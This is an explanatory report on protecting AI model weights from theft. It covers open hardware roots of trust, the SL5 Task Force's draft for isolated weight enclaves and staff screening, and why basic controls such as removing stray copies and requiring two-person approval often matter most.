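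Open designs would let outsiders inspect what they now have to trust. Since 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have supported Caliptra, an open-source root of trust designed to be built into larger chips. Google also helped start a similar project called OpenTitan. Developers are also working on an open standard for confidential computing on RISC-V, a processor design that anyone may use. Sahita and Patra (2024) reported in *Updates on RISC-V Confidential Computing (CoVE) ISA, non-ISA* that the specification had finished an internal review and that a first version ran in an emulator.

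Openness doesn't guarantee security, as Intel's attestation shows. The Fedora Project's *Intel SGX Software Stack* notes that Intel attests TDX machines with open-source enclave code, while other vendors use proprietary firmware. But the TEE.fail researchers extracted Intel's attestation key and not AMD's. An open design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it, because a finished chip can't be checked the way software can, by having two people compile the same source code and compare the results bit by bit.

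### The SL5 Task Force

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded a year earlier. The task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch to that level within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed, but this does not mean that they or their companies endorse the draft. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

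The draft's main use case is a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. The draft predicts that such a company would earn more from using the model internally than from selling access to it. It therefore cuts the whole SL5 network off from the outside, with no systems the public can reach. In 2025 Thiergart asked whether inference could continue at all at SL5. The draft allows it for the company's own staff and systems, but a developer that wants to sell a model over the internet would have to run it under weaker protection.

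The Weight Enclaves sit inside this network, behind hardware that limits how much data can leave. The draft sets no figure for the limit. To stay under it, a developer could remove the model's written-out reasoning and send only the final answer. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and any transfer too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible. As a speculative alternative, it suggests carrying the updates between sites by drive once a day.

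One proposal is for the accelerator chip itself to control who can read its memory. Nvidia's Blackwell falls short of this because its isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the main processor. Chipmakers would have to design this control into the chip before manufacturing, so developers need to ask for it years ahead.

Every staff member gets one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Two people must approve important operations on weights. The company rescreens its staff every 13 to 18 months, using a private version of the US government's security clearance form. The authors doubt that a private company can screen people well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service, and leave open whether the government has to help. Thiergart thinks the official clearance process is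 too slow for AI companies, many of whose engineers are not US citizens.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, no AI developer's current practices meet SL5, and on the present course AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches that level. Nevo proposes a national sprint for the same reason.

### What to pay for first

Most companies should spend first on ordinary security measures. RAND lists urgent steps that it considers mostly feasible, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, hardening the interfaces through which staff use the model, and starting an insider threat program. The list also includes confidential computing, but it protects only the systems where the company turns it on.

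A thief needs only one way in, so an owner gains most by closing the easiest one. Suppose a thief has a 30 percent chance of stealing the weights through the host of an inference server and an independent 60 percent chance of stealing them through a researcher's account or a forgotten copy. The overall chance of theft is then 72 percent. A perfect TEE on every inference server would lower that to 60 percent. Halving the other risk would lower it to 51 percent, and might require little more than deleting copies and canceling old accounts. These numbers are invented, but Thiergart's remark that weights sometimes sat on researchers' laptops suggests that the proportions are plausible.

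Some access controls on staff also help protect the weights without depending on a chipmaker. A laptop that runs only approved software and requires a hardware key to log in is much harder to take over with a stolen password. If changing the key service's policy requires a colleague's approval, an administrator acting alone cannot sell the weights.

The argument has limits, because a TEE that slows inference by a few percent is no longer a large expense, and some ordinary controls would do nothing against a cloud company's own staff. Chip features also take years to arrive, so a developer that waits to talk to chipmakers until it has secured its accounts will get those features too late. When the model runs on a customer's premises, the owner doesn't control the customer's employees, laptops or locks, and the easiest protection is to choose which models to send there.
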